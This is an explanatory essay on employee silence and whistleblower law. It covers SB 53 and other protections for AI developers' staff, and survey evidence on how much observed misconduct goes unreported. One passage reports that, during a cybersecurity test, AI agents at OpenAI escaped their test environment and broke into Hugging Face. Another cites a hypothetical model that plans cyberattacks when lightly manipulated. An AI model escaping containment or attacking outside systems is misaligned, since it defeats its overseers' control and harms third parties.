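# Organizational Silence: Why Employees with Legal Protection Still Do Not Report Wrongdoing

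## What employee silence is and what legal protection covers

Employee silence means knowingly withholding a concern about work from people who could act on it. Management scholars have studied it as a separate subject since about 2000. It matters most when the concern is wrongdoing, because employees often see fraud, unsafe products or abuse well before regulators or the public do. Legislatures in many countries have responded by forbidding employers to punish people who report. Yet many employees who see wrongdoing and would be protected by such a law still tell no one who could stop it. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Employees may fear punishments too informal for the law to cover, expect a report to change nothing, feel loyal to the group, or keep quiet because everyone around them is quiet.

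This case is invented, but the law is real. An evaluator at a large AI developer in San Francisco tests new models before release. Her employer has published a safety framework, as California requires of companies its size, in which it promises to test for biological-weapons risk before every launch. A competitor is about to release a stronger model, so managers skip the test, launch their model, and publish a report stating that the test took place. The evaluator knows it didn't. The false report breaks California law. She tells nobody, although she may take what she knows to the state's attorney general, her employer may not punish her for doing so, and the company must notify her of these rights.

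### Silence, voice and whistleblowing

Whether someone counts as silent depends partly on whom they talk to. Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, a review of the field, adopts Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos's definition of silence as withholding what people really think of their circumstances at work from "persons who are perceived to be capable of effecting change or redress". The evaluator could complain to her husband every evening and still be silent in this sense.

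Silence also requires something to withhold, so Knoll excludes people like a colleague in sales who never learned of the skipped test. He includes people who say they agree when they privately disagree, and people who have a question and refuse to ask it. So the evaluator is silent if she says "fine by me" at the launch meeting despite her concern. Nobody else in the room could distinguish her from a colleague who had no concern, which is why surveys of reporting usually ask people whether they saw misconduct before asking whether they reported it.

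Voice is telling someone with authority about a problem, concern or idea. Much of it has nothing to do with wrongdoing, as when a nurse proposes a better shift plan. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organization, by a current or former member, to someone who may be able to stop it. Researchers mostly follow Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, who in 1985 counted disclosures inside the organization as well as the reports to regulators or newspapers that people usually mean by the word. An employee who tells her manager about a falsified report is therefore both using voice and blowing the whistle.

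The law protects only some whistleblowing. A protected disclosure is a report whose content, recipient and form meet the conditions of a particular whistleblower statute. Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing includes reports of lawful practices that are immoral or illegitimate, which many statutes do not cover. If the evaluator gave her story to a reporter, she would be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but California's AI statute would not protect her because it does not list the press as a recipient.

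### From managers' beliefs to a climate of silence

Timidity might explain why one employee stays quiet, but it is a poor explanation when hundreds of people in the same organization withhold the same kind of information. Morrison and Milliken (2000) named this collective phenomenon in *Organizational silence* and proposed a model of how it arises. According to Knoll, the two professors had noticed that critical issues went unspoken in their own universities.

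Morrison and Milliken's model starts with managers, who tend to dislike negative feedback, especially from below. Many managers also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted, that management knows best, and that an organization is healthy when people agree and in trouble when they dissent. Morrison and Milliken expected these beliefs to be more common where, for example, people with financial backgrounds dominate the top team, or where top managers differ from the staff in gender, race or age.

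These beliefs shape how managers set up the organization. Managers who think employees have little to contribute let only a few people make decisions and see no need for formal channels to report bad news to management. Day to day, they dismiss or punish disagreement and do not ask what is going wrong.

Employees compare experiences, pass on stories about what happened to the last person who objected, and come to share the beliefs that speaking up about problems is not worth the effort and that it is dangerous. Morrison and Milliken called this a climate of silence. It forms more easily where employees work closely together and stay for a long time, because more of them hear these stories. It can also sustain itself, because a manager who never hears bad news has little reason to doubt that things are going well or that the employees who kept quiet had nothing useful to add.

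Morrison and Milliken built their theory from earlier research and did not test any of these links with new data. Some support came later, from interviews by Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published in 2003. Knoll reports that employees in these interviews held back because they feared being labeled negatively, damaging relationships and being punished.

If the model is even roughly right, it poses a problem for anti-retaliation law. A retaliation claim requires someone who retaliated, but in a climate of silence there may be no such person, because employees who believe that speaking up is dangerous never give a manager anything to punish. The evaluator may have learned to keep quiet from a story about a colleague who left before she arrived.

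### Three motives for saying nothing

Employees who share the same beliefs about speaking up may still have different reasons for staying silent. Pinder and Harlos had distinguished tense silence, in which a person wants to speak but is afraid to, from resigned silence, in which the person has given up. Linn Van Dyne, Soon Ang and Isabel Botero (2003) added a third kind and classified all three by motive.

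An employee's silence is acquiescent when she has concluded that speaking up would make no difference and has stopped looking for ways to do it. It is defensive when she weighs her options, expects speaking up to hurt her, and deliberately withholds what she knows to protect herself. It is prosocial when she keeps quiet to protect a colleague or the organization.

Prosocial silence is often a good thing. An employee who keeps a patient's records or a real trade secret to herself is doing her job. But the same motive can lead employees to cover up harm, as when the evaluator stays quiet because the manager who skipped the test is a friend with two children and a mortgage. Knoll argues more generally that silence that helps at one level can do damage at another.

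Defensive silence is the only kind that a ban on retaliation would obviously reduce. Telling a resigned employee that no one may punish her gives her no reason to think anyone will listen, and telling a loyal employee the same thing does not address her concern. An employee may also have more than one motive, and Van Dyne and colleagues argued that observers misread the motives behind silence more easily than those behind speech, so a company that sees no reports could easily mistake resignation for contentment.

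### Where silence can enter

It is tempting to picture the decision to report as a single choice. In 1970 Bibb Latané and John Darley broke a similar decision into steps to explain why bystanders fail to help in emergencies, and Miceli and Near later adapted the approach to whistleblowing. Applied to the evaluator, the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. She notices the event. If another team runs the biological tests and she cannot see its records, she may never learn that one is missing. That is ignorance and not yet silence, although people can also take care not to find out.
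2. She judges it to be wrong. Perhaps someone approved an exception, or ran the test under another name. Doubts like these are reasonable, and waiting for them to clear up can take the place of ever raising them.
3. She judges it serious enough to report. The model has been out for a month and nothing has happened.
4. She decides that it is up to her. Her manager knows, the lawyers presumably know, and so do a dozen colleagues, any of whom could speak first.
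5. She weighs what a report would cost against what it would achieve. Fear, futility and loyalty all bear on this step, and a legal protection she has heard of and believes in may tip the balance.
6. She chooses a channel: her manager, an anonymous internal system, the attorney general, a journalist. Silence can enter even here. She may tell someone who has no power to act, or tell her manager, hear nothing back, and let the matter drop.

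People don't always follow these steps in order. They may return to earlier ones, and a first report that leads to no action changes how they judge the next event. Knoll also stresses that silence is not always a conscious choice. Someone who learned early in life not to contradict a superior may never reach the weighing at step five. Still, the sequence helps show where the law has an effect, which is mainly at the last two steps. An employee who has already dismissed the problem at step two or four has no reason to use a protected channel.

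### How an anti-retaliation claim works

Suppose the evaluator reports to the attorney general and loses her job two months later. To win a retaliation case in the United States, she generally has to establish four things. The details below come from section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, as published by FindLaw. The section is part of SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI systems.

The first is a protected disclosure. Under section 1107.1, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation of SB 53 or a sufficiently grave danger. She is protected even if she turns out to be mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable when she reported.

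She must also show that her employer knew she had reported, because a manager who didn't know cannot have fired her for it. Anonymity is the best protection against punishment, but it can make this knowledge harder to prove. If colleagues guess who the source was and her manager acts on the rumor, she has to prove that he had heard it.

The employee must also have suffered an adverse action. Dismissal, demotion or a pay cut leaves a record that a court can examine. Informal retaliation, such as dull assignments, exclusion from meetings or negative comments to the next employer, is much harder to prove.

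The dispute is usually over causation, and California's rule on causation favors employees. An employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, even if it wasn't the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

If an employee fired for reporting wrongdoing wins her case, the court can award damages and attorney's fees. These remedies come only after she has reported and lost her job, and they may not restore everything she lost. An employee deciding whether to speak is therefore comparing harm she would suffer soon with compensation she might receive years later, and only if she wins.

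SB 53 softens this. While the case is pending, an employee may ask the court for a temporary order, and she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. This could get the evaluator back to work within weeks. But the remedy is available only after a violation, and a court cannot make her team trust her again.

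### What protects AI developers' staff in late 2026

Staff in California have two layers of protection. The older one, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, either to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority over them or power to correct the problem. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, created new legal duties for AI developers, so their employees can also report violations of those duties under section 1102.5. SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model above a very high threshold of computing power, and most of its duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported safety incidents and failure to follow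 the company's own published framework among the things any employee can now report.

SB 53 also added protections for "covered employees", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on what the company is doing about a report, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report. Contracts may not block these disclosures.

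The Institute for Law & AI finds several weak points in SB 53's employee protections. It is unclear whether "covered employee" includes anyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team. Contractors, who often do safety testing, are not protected. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law. A $10,000 fine would hardly deter a business with revenue above $500 million, so most of the deterrence has to come from the employee's own lawsuit. Moses (2026), in the November 2026 *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, still lists SB 53 as current law but notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI legislation.

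Other states are following. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* it takes effect on January 1, 2027. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, summarizes the law's whistleblower rules as close to California's, except that a related amendment to the state's general whistleblower law names no permitted recipient, so it may protect disclosures to the press. Accounts of New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, conflict. METR's overview treats its obligations as largely the same as California's, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists whistleblower protection as a difference. The conflict matters less because AI employees in New York can already sue under section 740 of the state's labor law, as the law firm Debevoise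 points out in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. METR describes this as enforceable protection for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer on a California contract would not be covered. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of an EU code of practice, which commits them not to retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. The European AI Office takes reports through an online tool.

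No U.S. federal statute is specific to AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. Its remedies would include reinstatement, back pay and compensation, according to a press release reposted by Capitol Releases. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. A discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has an anti-retaliation section. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026, and Grassley's original bill will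 lapse if this Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing it.

### Dangers that break no law

The invented evaluator had an easy legal case because her employer lied in a document that the law regulates. Many of the dangers that worry AI staff involve no such violation. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

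In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) give an example in which a routine test shows that a new model, with a little manipulation by the user, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company, under pressure to release the model, adds safeguards that staff consider easy to get around, and misrepresents the results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal, and doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any recourse.

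They were writing before SB 53 became law. If the company describes its test results truthfully and releases the model anyway, the statute would protect a covered employee only for reporting a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below that threshold. The danger must also take one of a few listed forms, and the Institute for Law & AI reads the definition as excluding cyberattacks that a human directs, however large. The employee might argue that an attack on infrastructure would injure more than 50 people, but she would be risking her job on that prediction.

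For everyone else at the company, protection depends on a violation, and one of the main kinds is a breach of the framework that the company wrote itself. If that framework promises little, employees have less to report. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had warned California that companies have a reason to keep their policies weak if protection depends on breaches of those policies. SB 53 also covers other violations, but it still creates some of the same incentive.

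An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how high the thresholds are. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that a state emergency official said at an August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under SB 53. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI is more cautious, calling it "far from clear" whether the state reporting laws applied. Those laws impose duties on companies. Employee protection is a separate question, but it depends on some of the same definitions, and it may be weaker for a warning that could have prevented the break-in than for a report made afterwards. An employee who reported the break-in afterwards could arguably say that she was reporting a computer crime, which section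 1102.5 would cover. One who had warned the government beforehand that the test environment was unsafe would have had no crime to report, and Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would have protected her.

Legislators have closed this kind of gap for other workers. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law, and railroad workers may report hazardous conditions. Illinois and New York have similar rules for employees in general, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that in New York a risk of significant harm to even one person can be enough. Grassley's bill would apply the federal employees' standard to AI companies nationwide and extend it to national security. It would still protect only reports made inside the company or to government officials, and Bullock and Arnold expect it would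 probably not cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

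## How much observed misconduct goes unreported

Depending on the survey, between 28% and 70% of people who see misconduct at work do not report it. The low figure is the median across 42 countries in 2022. The high figure comes from U.S. federal employees in 1980, two years after Congress banned reprisals against them for reporting. Much of the gap comes from how researchers asked the question, though workplaces also differ.

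Researchers usually express survey answers as a reporting rate, the share of observers who say they reported the misconduct they saw. A questionnaire that counts more people as observers can therefore change this rate even if nobody has behaved differently.

### Three decades of federal surveys

The best evidence on employees with legal protection comes from surveys by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears federal workers' appeals and studies the civil service. The Board published its first results in *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981) and repeated the survey in 1983, 1992 and 2010. A 1978 law already banned reprisals against federal employees who disclosed lawbreaking, waste or dangers to the public, and Congress strengthened it in 1989. The Board drew random samples from government records, and between 58% and 66% of those sampled replied.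 Each survey asked what wrongdoing they had personally observed, or had direct evidence of, in the previous twelve months.

| Year | Replies | How the Board asked about wrongdoing | Observed it | Reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8,592, from 15 agencies | Ten listed types | 45% | 30% |
| 1983 | 4,897, from most of the executive branch | One general question | 23% | 30% |
| 1992 | 13,432 | One general question | 18% | 50%, or 60–62% counting those who told only friends, family or coworkers |
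| 2010 | About 42,000 | One general question | 11% | 65%, counting those who told only friends, family or coworkers |

The fall from 45% to 23% was almost as steep, to 25%, in the 14 agencies that took part both times. But it may not mean that wrongdoing declined, because the Board had changed its question. In 1980 it asked people for a yes or no on each of ten kinds of wrongdoing, from theft of federal funds to waste in a badly managed program. In 1983 it first asked whether they had observed "one or more illegal or wasteful activities", and sent only those who said yes on to the list.

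In *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), the Merit Systems Protection Board accepted that the new wording had probably had some influence, but doubted that it explained the whole drop because answers to most of the other questions moved much less. This argument is weak, since the Board had barely changed those other questions. Observation of wrongdoing also fell in every agency that took part in both surveys. A new questionnaire would produce that pattern, but so might the Reagan administration's campaign against waste, which was under way by then. The Board also mailed the 1980 survey to employees' homes and the 1983 survey to their offices, and the switch may have made some of them more guarded. Some of the decline may be real, but nobody can say how much.

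The reporting rate in the 14 agencies hardly changed, from 30% in 1980 to 31% in 1983. The longer list in the 1980 survey could have lowered that year's rate by picking up many trivial events that nobody bothered to report, but the Board asked each observer about only one event, usually the most serious, which may have prevented this. A difference in the forms could have raised the 1980 rate. The 1983 form included a warning that telling a coworker informally did not count as a report, while the 1980 form had no such warning and listed coworkers among the possible recipients.

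These early results disappointed people who had expected the 1978 law to lead employees to report wrongdoing. The Board concluded that there had been "no measurable progress" between the two surveys and suggested that legal protections alone might not be enough. It had no survey from before 1978, however, so the 30% could have been an improvement. Reporting rates also varied widely between agencies covered by the same law. In 1980 the rate was 22% in one agency and 51% in another.

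By 1992 the reporting rate had risen to 50%. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) attributes the rise partly to the 1989 law and partly to management programs that encouraged staff to point out problems. Both may have helped, but 87% of the people who had observed wrongdoing said their agency had never told them their rights if someone retaliated, so the law alone seems unlikely to have persuaded so many of them to report it.

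The question had also changed again by 1992. In 1983 the Board asked a yes-or-no question, "Did you report the activity to any individual or group?" In 1992 it asked people to mark everyone they had told on a list of possible recipients. Someone who had complained to her supervisor over lunch might well have answered no in 1983 because she didn't think of it as a report, but in 1992 she would have seen "immediate supervisor" on the list and marked it. Nobody has measured how much of the 20-point rise came from such cases.

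The Board's reporting rate for 1992 also depends heavily on what counts as a report. The rate was 50% without people who had told only friends, relatives or coworkers, and 62% with them. The Board sensibly left them out because these listeners usually can't do anything about the problem. Many of the people it left out were silent by the definitions used here.

The 2010 figure of 65% uses the looser definition, so it is not comparable with the 50%. By that definition, the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) puts the 1992 rate at 60%. The rise to 65% is doubtful evidence of progress. The share of observers who told their immediate supervisor fell from 36% to 33%, and the share who told a higher-level supervisor stayed at 20%. The only answer that grew much was "other", from 4% to 9%. The Board concluded that people's willingness to take action that could lead to change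 had not altered substantially. By the stricter definition, the 2010 rate was therefore probably still about half.

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of the whole workforce that saw wrongdoing and did not report it, which was about 16% in 1983 and 9% in 1992. If half of observers still reported in 2010, the share that year was between 5% and 6%. The decline since 1992 has come almost entirely from fewer people seeing wrongdoing. This trend is more believable than the sharp drop between 1980 and 1983 because the Board asked nearly the same question about observing wrongdoing in 1983, 1992 and 2010.

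The Merit Systems Protection Board has kept surveying federal employees, but its topics vary. Each survey usually combines core questions that the Board tracks over time with others that it writes for a particular study (Merit Systems Protection Board, 2025). The *2021 Merit Principles Survey* asked, for example, whether officials had punished or threatened employees who disclosed violations (Merit Systems Protection Board, 2021). The answers give some indication of an agency's climate, but they don't show what share of observed misconduct employees report.

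### Company surveys and who pays for them

Surveys of business employees tend to find far more misconduct, and often far more reporting. The largest comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a membership organization for people who run corporate ethics programs. For ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries through online panels between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 65% had observed misconduct in the past year, and 72% of those who saw it had reported it.

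ECI's observation rates are high partly because it asked about 26 specific types of misconduct and counted anyone who had seen at least one. These types include breaches of the company's own standards as well as breaches of the law. Observation rates ranged from 40% in Japan to 85% in Kenya, and reporting rates from 49% in Japan to 90% in India. Differences that large may partly reflect how people in different countries answer online questionnaires.

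In the United States, where the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) had 4,938 respondents, the reporting rate fell from 71% in 2020 to 62%. China's fell from 76% to 63%. Yet a second version of the results, ECI's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), says that reporting worldwide is "at a record high", because the global median rose from 68% to 72%. The 2020 median covered 10 countries and the later one 42, so the record could come largely from the countries ECI added. ECI asks readers to keep this change in mind. It gives no global trend from before 2020 because it had revised its questions.

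For its *Global Integrity Report 2024* (2024), the accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 5,464 people and found that 29% had personally reported misconduct in the past two years. That is a share of all respondents, including those who had seen nothing to report, so it is not a reporting rate and can't be compared with ECI's 72%.

EY's figures suggest that, among employees who aren't managers, roughly half to 90% of those who had a concern about misconduct reported at least one. Of all non-managers, 17% had reported misconduct in the past two years, and 19% had had a concern about misconduct that they chose not to report. The range is wide because some people may have done both, and the published percentages don't show how many. If nobody did, 36% of non-managers had a concern, and a little under half of them (17 out of 36) reported something. If everyone who reported one problem also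 kept quiet about another, only 19% had a concern, and nearly 90% of them (17 out of 19) reported something.

EY and ECI have a commercial or professional interest in the subject. EY's Forensic & Integrity Services business, which produced its survey, sells help with compliance and investigations. ECI promotes ethics programs and receives money from corporations, and KPMG, which also sells compliance advice, supported ECI's survey in 12 Latin American countries. Such sponsors benefit when misconduct looks common and better programs seem to be the solution, whereas the Merit Systems Protection Board has no such services to sell. The numbers from EY and ECI may still be sound, but their headlines deserve less trust than their tables.

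### The same 1,000 employees, two reporting rates

A hypothetical company shows how much question design alone can change the results. Over the past year, 400 of its 1,000 employees saw only minor misconduct, such as a colleague padding an expense claim. Of these, 300 mentioned it to a supervisor and 100 told nobody.

Another 200 employees saw something serious, such as a falsified test report. Eighty of them reported it to someone who could act. Of the 120 who did not, 60 had also seen and reported a padded expense claim during the year. The remaining 400 employees saw no misconduct.

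The first researcher hands out a list of 26 kinds of misconduct. She counts anyone who has seen any item as an observer, and anyone who has reported any item as a reporter. She finds 600 observers. Of these, 300 reported minor misconduct, 80 reported something serious, and 60 reported an expense claim but not something worse they had also seen. She therefore counts 440 of the 600 as reporters, a reporting rate of 73%.

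A second researcher asks the same people one screening question, whether they have personally observed any illegal activity at work. The 400 who saw only minor misconduct, such as a padded expense claim, don't think of it as illegal, so they answer no. The other 200 answer yes. Of these, 80 say they reported the most serious thing they saw, so his reporting rate is 40%.

Everyone answered both researchers truthfully and forgot nothing. Yet the first researcher would tell the board of directors that misconduct is rampant and that most people report it, while the second would say that it is fairly rare and usually goes unreported. The first survey finds a much higher reporting rate but also more people who reported nothing at all, 160 against 120. It also counts 60 people as reporters although they did not report the misconduct that mattered most. The evaluator who says nothing about a false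 safety report would be among them if she had complained about someone's expenses in March.

For most purposes the second researcher's reporting rate is more useful, because it concerns the event a company would most want to hear about. His observation rate is less reliable because it depends on what each person considers illegal. The Board's 1980 survey avoided both problems by prompting people with a list and then asking about a single event. Its reporting rate was 30%, so a long list does not by itself produce a high reporting rate. The rate rises when a survey counts people as reporters if they reported anything at all.

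The Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey came close to this experiment. When it asked a general question, 11% of federal employees said they had observed illegal or wasteful activity. It also asked about specific abuses in hiring and management that federal law forbids, such as nepotism and retaliation for whistleblowing. According to the Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices*, 34% had seen or experienced at least one of these. So at least two thirds of the people who described something unlawful when prompted had not mentioned it in answer to the general question. This is a large gap for one survey, though part of it may have other causes. The questions about specific abuses include things that happened to the respondents themselves, and at least in the 2021 version they cover two years instead of one.

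Memory probably affects measured reporting rates as well. A list can remind people of small incidents they would otherwise have forgotten. People may also remember an event better if they reported it, because a report leads to meetings and emails. That would make published reporting rates a little too high, especially in a survey like EY's that covers two years.

Reporting rates also depend on who answers the survey, and a survey that reaches mostly senior people will overstate how often employees report misconduct. More than three quarters of EY's respondents were managers or board members, and board members were three times as likely as ordinary employees to have reported misconduct (52% against 17%). The Board found a similar pattern in government. In 1983, 68% of observers in the senior executive service had reported what they saw, more than double the overall rate. Managers hear about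 more problems, and passing them on is often part of the job. The 1983 rate also varied by age and sex, at 40% for observers in their fifties and 18% for those in their twenties, and 34% for men and 22% for women.

Half of federal observers reported wrongdoing in 1992, when they had strong legal protection on paper. Thirty years later, ECI found a rate of 62% among American employees in business. The two surveys asked about different events and counted different things as reports, so the difference does not show that legal protection is useless or that it makes people quieter. The federal surveys do support the narrower conclusion that the share of observers who stay silent can remain large for decades under a law that forbids punishing them for reporting.

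### What people say they would do

In the Merit Systems Protection Board's first survey, federal employees overwhelmingly agreed that people should report fraud and waste and that doing so was in their agency's interest. Yet 70 percent of those who had seen fraud or waste had not reported it, and fewer than half of all respondents knew where to report it.

In 1992 the Merit Systems Protection Board asked all respondents, most of whom had seen no wrongdoing, how likely they would be to blow the whistle on various kinds of people. For an immediate supervisor, 69% said they would be very or somewhat likely to do it, compared with 76% for a coworker in their own group and 92% for an outside contractor. Among those who had seen wrongdoing that year, 50% had reported it to someone who might act. Even the 69% for supervisors is 19 points above this actual reporting rate, so the gap can't simply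 be due to observers having seen wrongdoing by their own supervisors.

Part of the gap comes from how the question was asked. People who say they are "somewhat likely" to report may still stay quiet. Respondents were also imagining a case in which they knew that someone had done wrong, and real cases are seldom so clear. When the Board asked federal employees in 2010 to imagine discovering wrongdoing the next day, 74% said that worries about having enough proof would affect their decision to at least some extent. People can easily overlook those worries when they predict what they would do about a hypothetical contractor.

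People come closer to their own predictions when lives or safety are at risk. In 1992, 96% of respondents said that a threat to people's lives would be a very important reason to report. Of those whose most serious observation was a danger to public health or safety, 78% had reported it, compared with 37% for theft of government property and 35% for someone using an official position for personal benefit.

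So employees' stated intentions are a poor guide to how many reports an organization will get. If nearly all of them say in a survey that they would report wrongdoing, the organization has learned only that they think they should.

### What the silent observers had seen

An overall reporting rate counts a padded expense claim the same as a danger to the public. The 1992 results by type suggest that people are more likely to withhold minor matters than serious ones. Still, 22% of those who saw a danger to the public did not report it, and these are the reports one would most want to receive. These silent witnesses made up roughly 0.2% of the sample, which represented more than two million federal employees. That scales up to nearly 4,000 people in a single year, though the estimate is very rough because it rests on a few dozen answers at most.

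These surveys count employees who saw a problem, and the number of separate problems was probably smaller. If ten employees see the same fraud and one reports it, a survey records a reporting rate of 10%, even though the organization has been told about the fraud. The Merit Systems Protection Board warned in its second report that many employees might have seen the same blatant case. In 1992, 12% of the observers who stayed silent said that someone else had already reported the problem. None of the surveys matches respondents to events, so they cannot show how much wrongdoing stayed hidden from everyone with the power to stop it.

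Some of what people saw may not have been wrongdoing. The most common complaint in every federal survey was waste in a badly managed program, and 70% of those who made it in 1992 were describing a program outside their own work group. The Merit Systems Protection Board pointed out that outsiders may not know why a manager made a particular decision. Some observers may therefore have stayed silent because they reasonably doubted that what they saw was wrongdoing.

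Surveys of current staff also miss people who have left. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board was puzzled to find respondents who said they had been fired for reporting, because the sample should have included fired employees only if the government had taken them back. Most people fired for reporting would never have received the questionnaire, and neither would those who saw wrongdoing, said nothing and resigned. If people who report leave more often than those who stay silent, the true reporting rate is higher than the published one, and the surveys are missing the people who fared worst after reporting.

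## The view that employees fear retaliation the law does not reach

A ban on retaliation helps only employees who fear something a court could recognize and undo. On this view, most employees fear informal retaliation instead. They expect to keep their jobs if they report wrongdoing, but they also expect colleagues to stop inviting them to meetings, the interesting work to go to other people, and a recruiter to hear two years later that they are difficult. If employees mainly fear this kind of retaliation, they may stay as quiet under a strong law as under a weak one.

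### Four punishments that leave little evidence

Suppose the evaluator reports the skipped safety test to California's attorney general, and her managers find out. Their lawyer tells them not to fire her, so they look for less obvious ways to punish her.

The easiest way to retaliate against an employee who reports wrongdoing is to exclude her. According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), the most common forms of retaliation that American employees described in 2023 were being ignored by coworkers and being ignored by a supervisor. Bad assignments, verbal abuse from coworkers and exclusion from decisions were nearly as common. Much of this retaliation comes from people who have no power to hire or fire anyone.

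The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006) that retaliation includes anything that might well deter a reasonable worker from complaining, but not petty slights. It was a discrimination case, but courts have since applied its test to some whistleblower laws. In the Court's example, a supervisor who doesn't invite an employee to lunch has usually done nothing unlawful, but may have if the lunch is a weekly training session that helps people advance. So the evaluator would have to show that a particular meeting mattered to her career, and her manager could reply that he was only trying to keep meetings small.

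He could also give her worse projects, which the law sometimes treats as retaliation. In the same case, a railroad had moved a forklift operator to harder and dirtier track work after she complained about her foreman, and the Court upheld the jury's verdict in her favor. But track work is plainly worse than driving a forklift. She would have a much harder time persuading a judge that testing a model's politeness is worse than testing it for biological risks, when somebody has to do both and the pay is the same. The main harm may be that she misses a promotion three years later.

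If the evaluator leaves, a prospective employer may call her old manager. A bad reference can be unlawful retaliation, but neither of them has a reason to tell her what was said. The manager can also hurt her chances without saying anything false, by pausing, confirming her dates of employment and declining to say more. She learns only that someone else got the job, so she can't tell whether the reference was the reason.

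Blacklisting is even harder to prove because it may not come from any single act. California forbids employers from using misrepresentation to keep a former employee from being hired. But if a hiring manager at another company hears from a friend that a candidate went to the government, and picks someone else, the manager has not misrepresented anything. Any evidence is scattered across companies where the candidate never worked.

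Even a court that believed all this would have trouble repairing the harm. The Department of Labor OIG (2020), the department's internal watchdog, lists reinstatement, back pay and restored benefits among the remedies for employees whose complaints have merit. These make up for losses that appear in a personnel file, but they would not undo social exclusion, such as the evaluator no longer being invited to lunch.

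### Forty interviews about unspoken concerns

The best-known evidence that employees fear social punishment comes from *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), for which Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. The employees worked in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

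The interviewers then asked why employees stayed silent. The most common fear was a negative label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" (30%), followed by damage to relationships (27.5%). Fewer people feared retaliation or punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion (22.5%), than thought speaking up would be futile (25%). One consultant said she was less worried about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family".

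With 40 people, these gaps are tiny. Twelve feared a label and nine feared punishment, and many gave several reasons. More people (13) cited their own inexperience or low rank than any single fear, although Milliken and colleagues treated this as strengthening the fears. The interviews show that social fears are common among young professionals, but not that they outrank fear of losing a job.

Milliken and colleagues suggest that being labeled a troublemaker can damage an employee's work. Her colleagues start to read her questions in meetings as attempts to cause trouble, trust her less, and leave her out of discussions. She then has difficulty getting information and help, so her work suffers, which seems to confirm that she was a problem all along. The researchers call this part of their argument speculative. They based it on what employees expected to happen and did not follow anyone who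 had spoken up.

If the sequence is right, it makes the employee's case harder to win. Under California's rule, a company can defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee whose colleagues have shunned her for a year may be performing badly by then, and the company could use her accurate performance reviews as evidence.

What the employees discussed in the interviews is a more important limit here than the small sample. Only a fifth mentioned an ethical or fairness issue they couldn't raise. The most common topic was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. One consultant, for example, said nothing about a coworker who had gone to the opera for three hours, which no whistleblower law covers. People who have seen a crime may worry less about being labeled, or they may worry more because the label would be "traitor".

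### Rules that employees learn before they need them

Many employees never estimate what would happen to them if they spoke up. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, describe beliefs about when it is dangerous or improper to speak up. People seldom question these beliefs and may never have put them into words.

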